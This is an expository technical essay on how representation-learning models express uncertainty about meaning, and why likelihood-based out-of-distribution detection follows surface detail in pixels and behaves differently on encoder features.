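# Representation Learning and Uncertainty About Meaning

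## What it means for a model's uncertainty to be about meaning

Representation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a model learns to turn raw data, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, into a list of numbers. Later steps use that list to classify, search or predict. Many systems also use it to compute how sure the model is, expressed as a confidence, a density or a variance. What this figure reflects depends on how the model learned and on what makes the input difficult, as two photographs of animals illustrate.

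Kirchhof (2024), in *Uncertainties of Latent Representations in Computer Vision*, begins with a picture from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. It shows a penguin, but a viewer could as easily take it for a seal or perhaps a beaver. The picture does not contain enough information to identify the species, so a better model or a human expert could not identify it either. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, show a cheetah after a snowfall in South Africa. The snow is unusual and suggests a snow leopard.

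A model might give low confidence for both photographs. Low confidence would be right for the penguin, because the image doesn't show enough to identify the species, but for the cheetah it would only reflect how rarely cheetahs and snow appear together in the training data.

Both situations are common. Human annotators disagree about the class of 29.9% of the images in the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, according to earlier work that Kirchhof cites, and in one real-world dataset with only four classes the figure was 92.2%. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) reproduces a test in which an image-recognition system gave the label "cow" a confidence of 0.99 for a cow on an Alpine pasture. For a cow at the seashore, the five most confident labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", all at 0.97 or above. Unusual scenery therefore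 doesn't always lower a model's confidence and may instead shift it to other labels. A model can also make the opposite error. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) recounts that a model might label a lush hillside without any animals as a herd of grazing sheep.

### Inputs, features and the choice of what matters

A simple model of how data arise makes the difference precise. Write an input as

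$$x = g(s, n),$$

where the semantic variable $s$ is the part of the cause that the user cares about, such as the species, and the nuisance variable $n$ is everything that changes the input without changing its intended meaning, such as lighting, camera angle or phrasing. The function $g$ stands for the process that produces the data. An encoder is a learned function $f$ that maps the raw input to a vector $z = f(x)$, and the entries of that vector are the features, also known as the representation or embedding. An uncertainty score $u$ is a further number computed from $z$. An ordinary encoder assigns one exact vector to the clear penguin and one exact vector to the doubtful one, so a later step has no sign that the second picture was ambiguous.

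Features are invariant if they stay the same when only the nuisance variable changes, $f(g(s,n)) = f(g(s,n'))$. They are sufficient for $s$ if they keep all the information the input contains about $s$, so that $p(s \mid z) = p(s \mid x)$. Neither property implies the other. An encoder that outputs the same vector for every photograph is invariant but keeps no information about $s$, while one that copies the pixels is sufficient but not invariant. The information bottleneck formalizes the tradeoff between how much information features keep about the target and how much they keep about the input.

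*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) uses the same model of the data, but calls $s$ "content" and $n$ "style". It lets content influence style, just as an image of a cow is more likely to contain grass, and it assumes that $g$ is invertible. Under this assumption every image has exactly one possible cause, so the doubtful penguin cannot exist. An image is ambiguous only if two different meanings can produce it, that is, if $g(s,n) = g(s',n')$ with $s \neq s'$.

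Nothing in the pixels marks one variable as semantic and another as nuisance. Tasks are "always defined by humans", as Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, put it. A researcher mapping habitats from the same animal photographs would treat the snow as the meaning and the cheetah as the nuisance. People make the choice in several ways:

- Labels: whoever names the classes decides which differences count.
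- Augmentations, meaning artificial changes such as random crops, flips, blur and colour distortion. The designer picks changes that should leave the meaning alone, which von Kügelgen and colleagues regard as arguably a form of weak supervision.
- Paired data, such as a photograph and its caption, where the information that both members share stands in for the meaning.
- A rule for grouping answers. If "Paris" and "It is Paris" count as one answer from a language model, then the wording is a nuisance variable.

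The choice of views can have unintended effects. Two views of one image share its subject, but they may also share style, background and accidental regularities, so agreement between views does not determine which distinctions the features preserve. In *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026) give the example of face photographs with altered colours, where the features might preserve whether a person is smiling but lose the colour of their hair. They prove that, for an idealised training objective, an encoder with $r$ features keeps the $r$ independent patterns that are most stable between views. A later task succeeds only to the extent that it overlaps with those patterns.

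Janouskova and colleagues also object to calling backgrounds a nuisance. A particular dog may be recognizable by the owners standing nearby. In an experiment they cite, a classifier that saw only backgrounds correctly identified nearly 75% of the ImageNet images that a classifier restricted to the objects got wrong. In the notation above, $s$ and $n$ are correlated, and $n$ provides evidence about $s$ whenever the object is hard to see.

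### How encoders learn

In classification, the encoder feeds a final layer that computes a probability for each known class $k$:

$$p(y = k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(w_k^\top z)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j^\top z)}.$$

Training adjusts the encoder and the weights $w_k$ to minimise $-\log p(y \mid x)$ for the correct label $y$. This pulls the representations of images in the same class together and keeps different classes apart. The usual confidence score is the largest class probability. Since the probabilities sum to one over the known classes, the model must divide all of the probability among known species even when the image shows an animal of an unknown species.

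Reconstruction needs no labels. A second network, the decoder $d$, reconstructs the input from the features, and training minimises an error such as $\|x - d(f(x))\|^2$. Likelihood models, which are closely related, fit a probability density $p_\theta(x)$ to the data by maximising the average of $\log p_\theta(x)$. Features that must permit reconstruction have to retain a lot of information about the input, which keeps them from becoming uninformative, as Balestriero and LeCun (2025) point out in *LeJEPA*. But such an objective gives no special weight to the semantic variable, so an error in a patch of grass counts as much as an equal error in the animal's face.

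Contrastive learning compares features with each other and never rebuilds the input. Take $K$ images and make two augmented views of each, with features $z_i$ and $z_i'$. Training pulls the two views of one image together (a positive pair) and pushes views of different images apart (negative pairs). The most widely used objective is InfoNCE, which von Kügelgen and colleagues write as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_i')/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j')/\tau)}\right].$$

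Here $\mathrm{sim}$ measures similarity, for example by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. Each fraction is the probability of picking the right partner for view $i$ out of $K$ candidates. The negative pairs discourage the encoder from giving all images the same features, since that would make every fraction $1/K$, which is random guessing, and give a loss of $\log K$ per image.

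A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts the features of one part or view of the data from those of another. *Social-JEPA* (2026) gives the prediction term, and *Beyond Isotropy in JEPAs* (2026) the general form with a second term added. Together they amount to

$$\mathcal{L} = \left\| p_\phi(f(x_c)) - \mathrm{sg}(f(x_t)) \right\|^2 + \lambda\, R(Z),$$

where $x_c$ is the visible context, $x_t$ the target and $p_\phi$ a small predictor network. The operation $\mathrm{sg}$ stops the training step from adjusting the encoder through the target. The term $R(Z)$, with weight $\lambda$, penalises a degenerate distribution of features. Without it, or some other safeguard, the encoder could map every input to one point and predict perfectly. Partial versions of this failure also occur, in which the features use only a few of their dimensions. A related failure, feature collapse,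 is the mapping of different inputs, unfamiliar ones included, to the same features, so that a new animal lands on top of a known one.

Balestriero and LeCun's $R$ is a penalty that pushes the features towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction. How well it works in practice is disputed. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) constructed batches of 256 feature vectors confined to 32 of 64 dimensions, and the statistical test behind the penalty still accepted 90% of these batches as evenly spread.

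The prediction term alone also doesn't determine the coordinates of the feature space. *Social-JEPA* notes that when prediction error is zero, it stays zero if you apply any invertible linear map to the features and adjust the predictor to match. Such a map can stretch one direction and shrink another, so a distance or variance in feature space has no fixed meaning until something else determines the coordinates. Identifiability proofs address this by showing that an objective can only be optimised by recovering the real variables behind the data, up to a stated transformation.

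### Kinds of uncertainty and ways to score them

Textbooks divide uncertainty in two. Aleatoric uncertainty remains because the input itself is ambiguous or the outcome is random. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more training data could remove it. A common formula for the split imagines a collection of plausible models $\theta$ and divides the entropy $H$ of their averaged prediction, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are:

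$$H(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[H(y \mid x, \theta)\right] + I(y; \theta \mid x).$$

The expectation is the average of the individual models' uncertainties and counts as aleatoric uncertainty. The mutual information $I$ measures how much the models' predictions differ and counts as epistemic uncertainty.

The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than it looks. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) considers a learner that has narrowed its options to two models, one certain of "yes" and the other certain of "no". With equal weight on each, the formula gives an aleatoric part of zero and an epistemic part of $\log 2$, the maximum. A rival school measures epistemic uncertainty by how many models remain plausible, and by that measure the same learner has almost none. In practice, the paper also reports rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 for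 estimates of the two parts across a wide range of methods.

Epistemic uncertainty is also not the same as uncertainty that more data can reduce. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which the answer depends on a hidden coin toss. No amount of data from the setting where the model operates reveals the toss, but one observation of a different kind does. Mutual information classes all of this uncertainty as epistemic, even though more of the usual training data removes none of it. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) concludes that uncertainty is reducible only relative to a stated resource. This seems right for the penguin example too. The model's uncertainty is aleatoric if the resource is more training photographs, but a second, closer photograph of the penguin would remove it. *JUCAL* (2026) likewise allows that extra measurements can reduce aleatoric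 uncertainty.

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 should be correct. For language models, the relevant version is often semantic calibration, which groups answers that mean the same thing and applies the same requirement to the probabilities of those meanings. Calibration is an average over many cases and can be easy to achieve. If half the pictures in a collection show penguins, a model that answers "penguin" with confidence 0.5 for every picture is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which pictures are doubtful.

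An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source than the training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two types of shift. A semantic shift introduces new categories, such as a species absent from the training data. A covariate shift changes the appearance of inputs but leaves the labels valid, such as a cheetah standing in snow.

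Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shift, in which inputs change in appearance but not in category. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on combining detectors, counts such inputs as in-distribution because a classifier ought to handle them. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) calls for detecting both covariate shift and new categories, since a vision system may perform worse at night even when it meets only familiar categories. Which position fits depends on the detector's purpose, because a detector meant to warn that the system is less reliable may flag those night images, while one meant to report unknown kinds of object should not.

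Most work on detection reports the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold on the score varies. The area under it equals the chance that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Because the AUROC depends only on how the score ranks cases, a score can reach 1 and still be badly calibrated. The result also depends on which negative cases the tester chose.

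### What to keep and what to discard

In an early review, *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) describe good features as useful input to a later predictor. Such features are expressive, meaning that a moderate number of them can distinguish a huge number of inputs, and the more abstract ones stay the same under local changes of the input. According to the review, a good representation in a probabilistic model often captures the posterior distribution of the factors behind the input, which is the probability of each possible cause given that input. For the doubtful penguin, this would be a spread of probability over penguin, seal and beaver, which a single vector need not record.

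The review also distinguishes two easily confused aims, which differ in "the preservation of information". Invariant features discard a factor of variation, while disentangled features keep all the factors and separate them. An encoder with disentangled features for the cheetah would store the species in some entries and the snow in others, so a species classifier could ignore the snow entries and a habitat classifier could read them. Bengio and colleagues preferred disentangled features because it is often hard to know in advance which variations a later task will need, and they advised discarding as little as is practical. They left open which training objective would achieve this. *Self-Supervised Disentanglement by Leveraging Structure in Data Augmentations* (2023) follows the same preference, using the structure of the augmentations to recover separate style variables, whereas earlier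 analyses of augmentation treated style as something to discard.

The choice determines whether an uncertainty score computed from the encoder's features can react to the snow. If the encoder has discarded the snow, no such score can react to it, even when the snow is the only clue to what is going on.

### Three tests

Whether a score is about meaning comes down to how it behaves under three kinds of change.

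A model passes the ambiguity test if its uncertainty rises when the meaning is ambiguous. Its uncertainty score should grow with the spread of $p(s \mid x)$, and entropy is the natural measure of that spread. An image that could equally be a penguin, a seal or a beaver has an entropy of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, while an unmistakable penguin has zero. The score can be compared with disagreement among human annotators. Some encoders behave this way to a small degree without being trained to. Das and Chaudhari prove that, when an image's views have features of equal length, the JEPA term that aligns views multiplies the disagreement between those views by the squared length of the features. Shorter features for images whose views disagree therefore reduce the loss. In their trained encoder, the ferret images farthest from the class centre did have shorter features, though distance from the centre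 is only a stand-in for ambiguity as people judge it.

The novelty test measures whether uncertainty rises when the meaning is new. If a model has no category for a species, a sharp photograph of it is new to the model but not ambiguous, since a zoologist could name the species at once. Another photograph can help with an ambiguous image, but a new species requires new training data. The usual measure is the AUROC for separating unseen classes from familiar ones. Such results can be misleading when the pictures of the new classes also look different. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that the detectors of the time relied heavily on covariate shift, and that their performance dropped significantly once the familiar classes also appeared in an unfamiliar style.

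An uncertainty score passes the surface test if it stays about the same when only the surface changes, so that $u(g(s,n)) \approx u(g(s,n'))$. The test applies only when the meaning can still be recovered from the new surface. If darkness hides the animal, $p(s \mid x)$ widens and the score should rise. A constant score passes the surface test but fails the other two, so a result on one test means little without the others.

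Failures on the surface test can be large. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on photographs of skin lesions without ink marks, then tried to detect photographs with them. One standard detector, the Mahalanobis score, measures how far an image's features are from those of the training data, giving less weight to directions in which the training features vary a lot. Its AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink. Most of the 40 detection methods in the study performed worse when the marks did not resemble the part of the image that mattered for the classification. The researchers ruled out a quirk of the dataset by recolouring marks in existing photographs, and they attribute the effect to colour changes along the directions to which the Mahalanobis score gives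 less weight. Ink colour does not change the diagnosis, so a score that depended only on the lesion would have been the same for both colours.

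## Why likelihood over raw data follows surface detail, and what changes in feature space

In 1994 Christopher Bishop proposed detecting unfamiliar inputs without labels by fitting a probability distribution to the training data and distrusting any input with a low probability under it. This method can fail badly on photographs, and we can see why by looking at the probability of a single image.

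### The cost of meaning and the cost of surface

Suppose the data are discrete, like images whose pixels take whole-number values, and suppose each input has only one possible cause, so that $x$ determines both $s$ and $n$. Observing $x$ is then the same event as the cause being $(s, n)$, and the product rule gives

$$p(x) = p(s, n) = p(s)\,p(n \mid s), \qquad \log p(x) = \log p(s) + \log p(n \mid s).$$

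It helps to count in bits. An outcome with probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a one-in-eight outcome costs 3 bits, and a cheaper image is a more probable one. Compare a dog in long grass with a pangolin against a clear sky, in a collection where pangolins are about a thousand times rarer than dogs. The rarer animal costs 10 extra bits, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Grass is expensive because each blade adds detail that the rest of the picture doesn't predict, whereas one patch of clear sky looks much like the next. Say the sky saves 300 bits:

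| Picture | Object | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in long grass | 3 bits | 8,000 bits | 8,003 bits |
| Pangolin against clear sky | 13 bits | 7,700 bits | 7,713 bits |

The pangolin picture takes 290 fewer bits to encode than the dog picture, so it is $2^{290}$ times as probable. This is true even though pictures of dogs in grass are far more common as a group, because grass can look so many different ways that any single photograph of it is extremely improbable.

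The imbalance is even greater in real images. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values, and one of the models described below uses about 3.46 bits to encode each, or roughly 10,600 bits in total. Specifying which of ten equally common classes the photograph belongs to takes 3.3 bits, about 0.03% of that total.

If pangolins never occur, then $p(s) = 0$ and its logarithm is minus infinity, which no background can offset. The true distribution would therefore assign zero probability to every new kind of object. A trained model can't be relied on to do the same, because it never receives $s$ separately and has to spread some probability over pictures outside its finite training set. What it has learned about pixels determines how much of that probability a new object gets.

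### House numbers that are more probable than the training data

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the idea on several kinds of model, and most closely on Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow is an invertible network $f$ that turns images into vectors with a simple distribution $p_z$, usually a Gaussian. This makes the density exactly computable:

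$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right|.$$

The second term corrects for how much $f$ expands or contracts the space around $x$.

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of everyday things such as dogs and trucks, gave a higher likelihood to photographed house numbers from SVHN than to new CIFAR-10 photographs, although the house numbers should have been less likely. The house numbers took 2.389 bits per value and the new CIFAR-10 photographs 3.464, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. The difference is about 3,300 bits per image. With a model trained on the clothing pictures in FashionMNIST, handwritten digits from MNIST took 1.833 bits per value and new clothing pictures 2.958. The same thing happened with PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the previous ones, and with variational autoencoders. Averaging five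 Glow models made almost no difference. A Glow trained on house numbers, however, did not give CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per value.

The expansion term at first seemed responsible, because the house numbers scored slightly lower than CIFAR-10 on $p_z$ and clearly higher on expansion. But a version of Glow whose expansion is the same everywhere still gave the house numbers the higher likelihood. For that version, Nalisnick and colleagues approximated $\log p$ by a second-order expansion around the average image, which is nearly the same in both collections. The expected gap in log-likelihood is then

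$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left[ H \left( \Sigma_{\text{SVHN}} - \Sigma_{\text{CIFAR}} \right) \right],$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of $\log p$ and each $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix. With a Gaussian $p_z$ the curvature is negative. House-number pixels also vary less in all three colour channels, so the difference in variance is negative too, and the product is positive whatever values the model's parameters take. If this is right, then moving every pixel towards mid-grey should raise an image's likelihood. The researchers tried it on both collections, and it did.

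### Subtracting the surface

Researchers soon offered explanations, and most also proposed a fix. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a sequence model on DNA from known bacteria. Its likelihood separated unknown bacteria from known ones with an AUROC of only 0.626, because it depended heavily on a sequence's share of the letters G and C. That share ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria, and an unknown species can easily have the same share as a known one.

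Their repair splits the input into a background part $x_B$ and a semantic part $x_S$, which they assume to be independent. They train a second model, $p_{\theta_0}$, on corrupted copies of the training data, in which random substitutions (typically at 10% to 20% of positions) break up the meaningful patterns. If both models capture the background equally well, it cancels in the ratio:

$$\log \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)} \approx \log \frac{p_\theta(x_S)}{p_{\theta_0}(x_S)}.$$

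The background statistics are not guaranteed to cancel in the ratio. *Resultant* (2024) shows that the ratio widens the average gap between familiar and unfamiliar data only if the background model gives the unfamiliar data a higher average likelihood than the familiar data. The method is also difficult in practice because, as *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) points out, someone first has to discover what the background statistics are and then train a model of them.

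A file compressor can take the place of the background model. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, noticed that a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gave its highest likelihoods to flat colours and its lowest to random noise. When they averaged noise images over larger and larger blocks, which makes them simpler and changes nothing else, the likelihood rose at every step. Across all their datasets, the correlation between likelihood and compressed file size was below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10. They therefore subtract the compressed size $L(x)$, in bits per value, from the model's own cost:

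$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x).$$

A compressor implicitly assigns each input the probability $2^{-L(x)}$, so this score is also a likelihood ratio, with the compressor as a general-purpose background model. When Glow was used to distinguish house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, the score raised its AUROC from 0.083 to 0.950.

House numbers are an easy case for this repair, however, because they differ from CIFAR-10 in complexity as well as in meaning. CIFAR-100 contains similar small photographs of other kinds of object, and on these the corrected score reached only 0.736 with Glow and 0.535 with the autoregressive model PixelCNN++. Even 0.736 overstates how well the method detects new kinds of object, because Serrà and colleagues compared unfamiliar images with the training images themselves. By that measure, new CIFAR-10 photographs scored 0.618, although they show the same kinds of object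 as the training images. When two sets of images differ little in surface detail, subtracting that difference leaves little signal about the objects they show.

The architecture of the model also matters. Polina Kirichenko and co-workers showed in 2020 that the built-in biases of normalizing flows lead them to learn correlations between pixels more than what the image shows, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) recounts. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, have a similar weakness despite their different architecture. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that image complexity strongly affects the part of their likelihood that comes from low noise levels, and proposed another ratio to correct for it.

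Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, looked for the meaning inside a single model. A hierarchical variational autoencoder describes an image with several layers of hidden variables, $z_1$ to $z_L$, where the lowest layers hold edges and similar detail and the highest tend to hold more of the meaning. The researchers found that a model trained on clothing could reconstruct handwritten digits surprisingly well, because its lowest layers had learned generic features that fit both. The lower layers also have many more dimensions, so they dominate the total. Their score compares two estimates of the log-likelihood,

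$$LLR^{>k}(x) = \mathcal{L}(x) - \mathcal{L}^{>k}(x).$$

The first estimate, $\mathcal{L}$, uses values for all the layers inferred from the image. The second, $\mathcal{L}^{>k}$, uses inferred values only for the layers above $k$ and draws the lower ones from the model's distribution given the upper ones. A large difference between the two means that the upper layers cannot account for the image. For a model trained on images of clothing, with digits as the unfamiliar data, $\mathcal{L}$ alone had an AUROC of 0.268, while the difference had an AUROC of 0.984.

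Havtorn and colleagues also collected the results of the other repairs:

| Score and model | Clothing, then digits | CIFAR-10, then house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of Ren and colleagues, PixelCNN | 0.994 | 0.930 |
| Ratio of Ren and colleagues, variational autoencoder | 0.924 | 0.265 |
| Complexity score of Serrà and colleagues, Glow | 0.998 | 0.950 |
| Upper-layer score of Havtorn and colleagues | 0.984 | 0.891 |

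The drop from 0.930 to 0.265 shows how much a ratio can depend on its underlying model. The upper-layer score avoids a second model, but its figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers reported the $k$ with the highest AUROC for each dataset. Choosing $k$ this way requires examples of the unfamiliar data.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) offer a different explanation in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. They still use the likelihood, but argue that ordinary data need not lie where the density is highest. In a standard Gaussian with a large number of dimensions $d$, the density peaks at the origin, but almost every sample lies at a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$ from it. Similarly, a flat grey image might have a high density but be unlike any real sample. A detector should therefore flag unusually high likelihoods as well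 as unusually low ones.

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2021) objects that this account assumes the two collections can overlap, as though house numbers were possible but atypical CIFAR-10 photographs. Li and colleagues add that whether a point is typical depends on the quantity measured. The origin is very atypical in its distance from the centre, but typical in the average of its coordinates, which is close to zero for almost every sample.

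*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) makes the most direct case for likelihood ratios. It argues that the ratio is the principled method and that plain density is only a special case of it. It defines the semantics of the training data as the features that are absent from a chosen comparison distribution, so even grass would count as semantic if the comparison images showed only plain skies. This definition has the merit of making the choice of comparison explicit.

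### When a better density makes a worse detector

All these repairs are based on the assumption that the fault lies in surface detail, the architecture or how the score is interpreted. Li and colleagues argue that even a perfect density would be the wrong quantity for detection. A detector needs the probability that an input came from a source other than the training distribution. That probability depends on how likely the input is under the other source, which the training density gives no information about.

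They illustrate this in one dimension, with training data $X \sim N(0,1)$ and unfamiliar data $Y \sim N(2,1)$. A detector that uses the true training density ranks points by their distance from 0, so its AUROC is the probability that $|Y| > |X|$. That happens exactly when

$$Y^2 - X^2 = (Y - X)(Y + X) > 0.$$

Both factors have the distribution $N(2,2)$, and they are independent because $X$ and $Y$ have equal variances. Each factor is positive with probability $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2}) = \Phi(\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.921$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The product is positive if both factors are positive or both are negative, so

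$$\text{AUROC} = 0.921^2 + 0.079^2 \approx 0.855.$$

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best possible ranking uses the ratio of the two densities, $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x) = e^{2x-2}$. This ratio increases with $x$, so it gives the same ranking as $x$, with an AUROC of $P(Y > X) = \Phi(\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.921$. The two detectors disagree about points such as $x = -3$. The first detector flags this point because the density there is low, but if training and unfamiliar data are equally common, the point is about 3,000 times more likely to be training data.

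Li and colleagues then consider the model $N(\mu, 1)$ with an adjustable mean. Setting $\mu = 0$ fits the training data perfectly. As $\mu$ moves towards minus infinity, the fit becomes arbitrarily bad, but the density comes to rank points by $x$ and detection becomes optimal. Choosing $\mu$ this way requires knowing where the unfamiliar data lie. If they were centred on −2, ranking by $x$ would score 0.079, while the true density would still score 0.855, so a density is a reasonable hedge when the kind of novelty is unknown.

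Their experiments show the same conflict on real data:

- They fitted a Gaussian mixture, with one cluster per class, to the features that ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, computes for ImageNet photographs. Gradually replacing the estimated covariance with a plain identity matrix made the fit to the training distribution worse. Detection of ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from other classes, improved at every step.
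- With RealNVP, a normalizing flow, they trained models of several sizes on celebrity faces and tried to detect CIFAR-10 images. The models with the lowest likelihoods detected poorly, but beyond a certain point better likelihoods came with a falling AUROC.
- The Diffusion Transformer, a much more capable image generator trained on ImageNet, detected photographs from iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals, fairly well and failed badly on close-up photographs of textures. Even after the researchers added noise to the texture images, the model could often reconstruct them accurately, although it had never trained on them.

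The mixture result uses encoder features rather than pixels, so even in feature space, a better density estimate isn't necessarily a better detector.

### Why density changes with the coordinates

There is a further difficulty for any continuous representation. Suppose $y = h(x)$ is an invertible relabelling of a one-dimensional input. Then

$$p_Y(y) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|h'(x)|},$$

so the density falls wherever $h$ stretches the axis and rises wherever $h$ compresses it. In the example above, take $h = \Phi$. The training data then spread evenly between 0 and 1, every point has a density of exactly 1, and the AUROC of the density falls from 0.855 to 0.5. No information is lost, since $h$ is invertible. The likelihood ratio stays the same, because both densities change by the same factor.

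This problem affects feature vectors but not discrete data, because renaming a discrete outcome doesn't change its probability. An invertible linear map divides all densities by the same constant, so it preserves their ranking, but an invertible nonlinear map can reorder the inputs completely. Low density in feature space is therefore meaningful only relative to the coordinates that training happened to produce.

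### Likelihood on encoder features

Defenders of likelihood can reply that those coordinates may still be good ones. If an encoder discards most of the nuisance variable and keeps only a remainder $m$, the decomposition becomes $\log p(z) = \log p(s) + \log p(m \mid s)$. The second term no longer includes details like every blade of grass, so the first may noticeably affect the total.

Ding, Aleksandraus and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, tested this. They first confirmed that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels still gives house numbers the higher likelihood. When they trained one on the features of a CIFAR-10 classifier instead, the house numbers became less likely, as they should be. To compute a likelihood, the method moves a feature vector along a smooth path from $t = 0$, where it is data, to $t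 = 1$, where it is Gaussian noise, and adds up the expansion along the way:

$$\log p_0(z(0)) = \log p_1(z(1)) + \int_0^1 \nabla \cdot f_\theta(z(t), t)\, dt.$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the learned velocity along the path, and the integral corresponds to the determinant in a normalizing flow. Training took about 12 minutes on one graphics card, because a feature vector is much smaller than an image.

The main benchmark used ImageNet as the familiar data and OpenImage-O, textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-O as the unfamiliar data. These are the average AUROCs for four encoders that share a vision transformer (ViT) architecture but were trained differently. The comparison method, nearest neighbours, scores an image by the distance from its features to similar training features.

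| Encoder | How it learned | Likelihood | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Class labels | 0.952 | 0.925 |
| DINOv2 | Self-supervised, 142 million images | 0.932 | 0.931 |
| DINO | Self-supervised, ImageNet | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| MAE | Reconstruction of hidden patches | 0.638 | 0.666 |

When the diffusion model also received the ViT's predicted class, its average rose to 0.9635, just above the best established method at 0.9623. So likelihood can work on features. Judging by the table, though, the encoder seems to matter much more than the likelihood does. For MAE, which learns by rebuilding pixels, the AUROC was 0.891 on textures but 0.414 on iNaturalist, worse than guessing. Likelihood was also weak with convolutional encoders. With ResNet-50d, for example, it reached 0.832, compared with 0.897 for nearest neighbours. Ding and colleagues suspect that the larger feature vectors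 of these encoders need a bigger diffusion model.

Performance on a medical benchmark depended strongly on the encoder. The diffusion model was trained only on healthy tissue and had to detect tumours. With the same likelihood method, the AUROC was 0.894 on features from Uni, an encoder trained on microscope images of tissue, and 0.613 on features from DINO, which was trained on everyday photographs. Little in DINO's training required it to learn the differences between tumours and healthy tissue.

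Ding and colleagues also found that more accurate likelihoods gave better detection, the opposite of what Li and colleagues found with Gaussian mixtures. The results do not strictly contradict each other, because the experiments differed. Ding and colleagues varied the depth and training of diffusion models on DINOv2 features, while Li and colleagues varied the covariance of a mixture on ResNet-50 features and used different unfamiliar images. Whether a better density helps probably depends on which directions in feature space it models more accurately. Modeling leftover surface detail more accurately could easily make detection worse.

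Features also bring the risk of feature collapse, and no density over the features can recover a difference that the encoder has erased.

### A density read from the encoder's Jacobian

Training a separate density model may be unnecessary. According to *Gaussian Embeddings* (Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues, 2025), a successfully trained JEPA already contains an estimate of the data density.

In the one-dimensional example, the map $\Phi$ spreads the training data evenly, so it must stretch the axis where the data are crowded and compress it where they are sparse. Its slope at $x$ equals the density at $x$, so we can recover the density by measuring how much the map stretches the axis there.

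The general derivation takes three steps:

1. In this account, the anti-collapse term in a JEPA's loss makes the features Gaussian. In many dimensions a suitably scaled Gaussian lies almost entirely on the surface of a sphere, and it covers that surface evenly. The density of the features is therefore roughly constant.

2. Let $J_f(x)$ be the encoder's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each feature with respect to each pixel. Its singular values $\sigma_k$ state how strongly the encoder stretches small changes to the input in each independent direction. A change of variables gives the density of the features as an integral over all inputs $u$ with the same features:

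$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = \int_{\{u \,:\, f(u) = f(x)\}} \frac{p_X(u)}{\prod_k \sigma_k(J_f(u))}\, du.$$

3. If $f$ is one-to-one, the integral has a single term. Since the left side is constant, $p_X(x)$ must be proportional to $\prod_k \sigma_k(J_f(x))$. Taking logarithms gives the score:

$$\text{JEPA-SCORE}(x) = \sum_k \log \sigma_k(J_f(x)).$$

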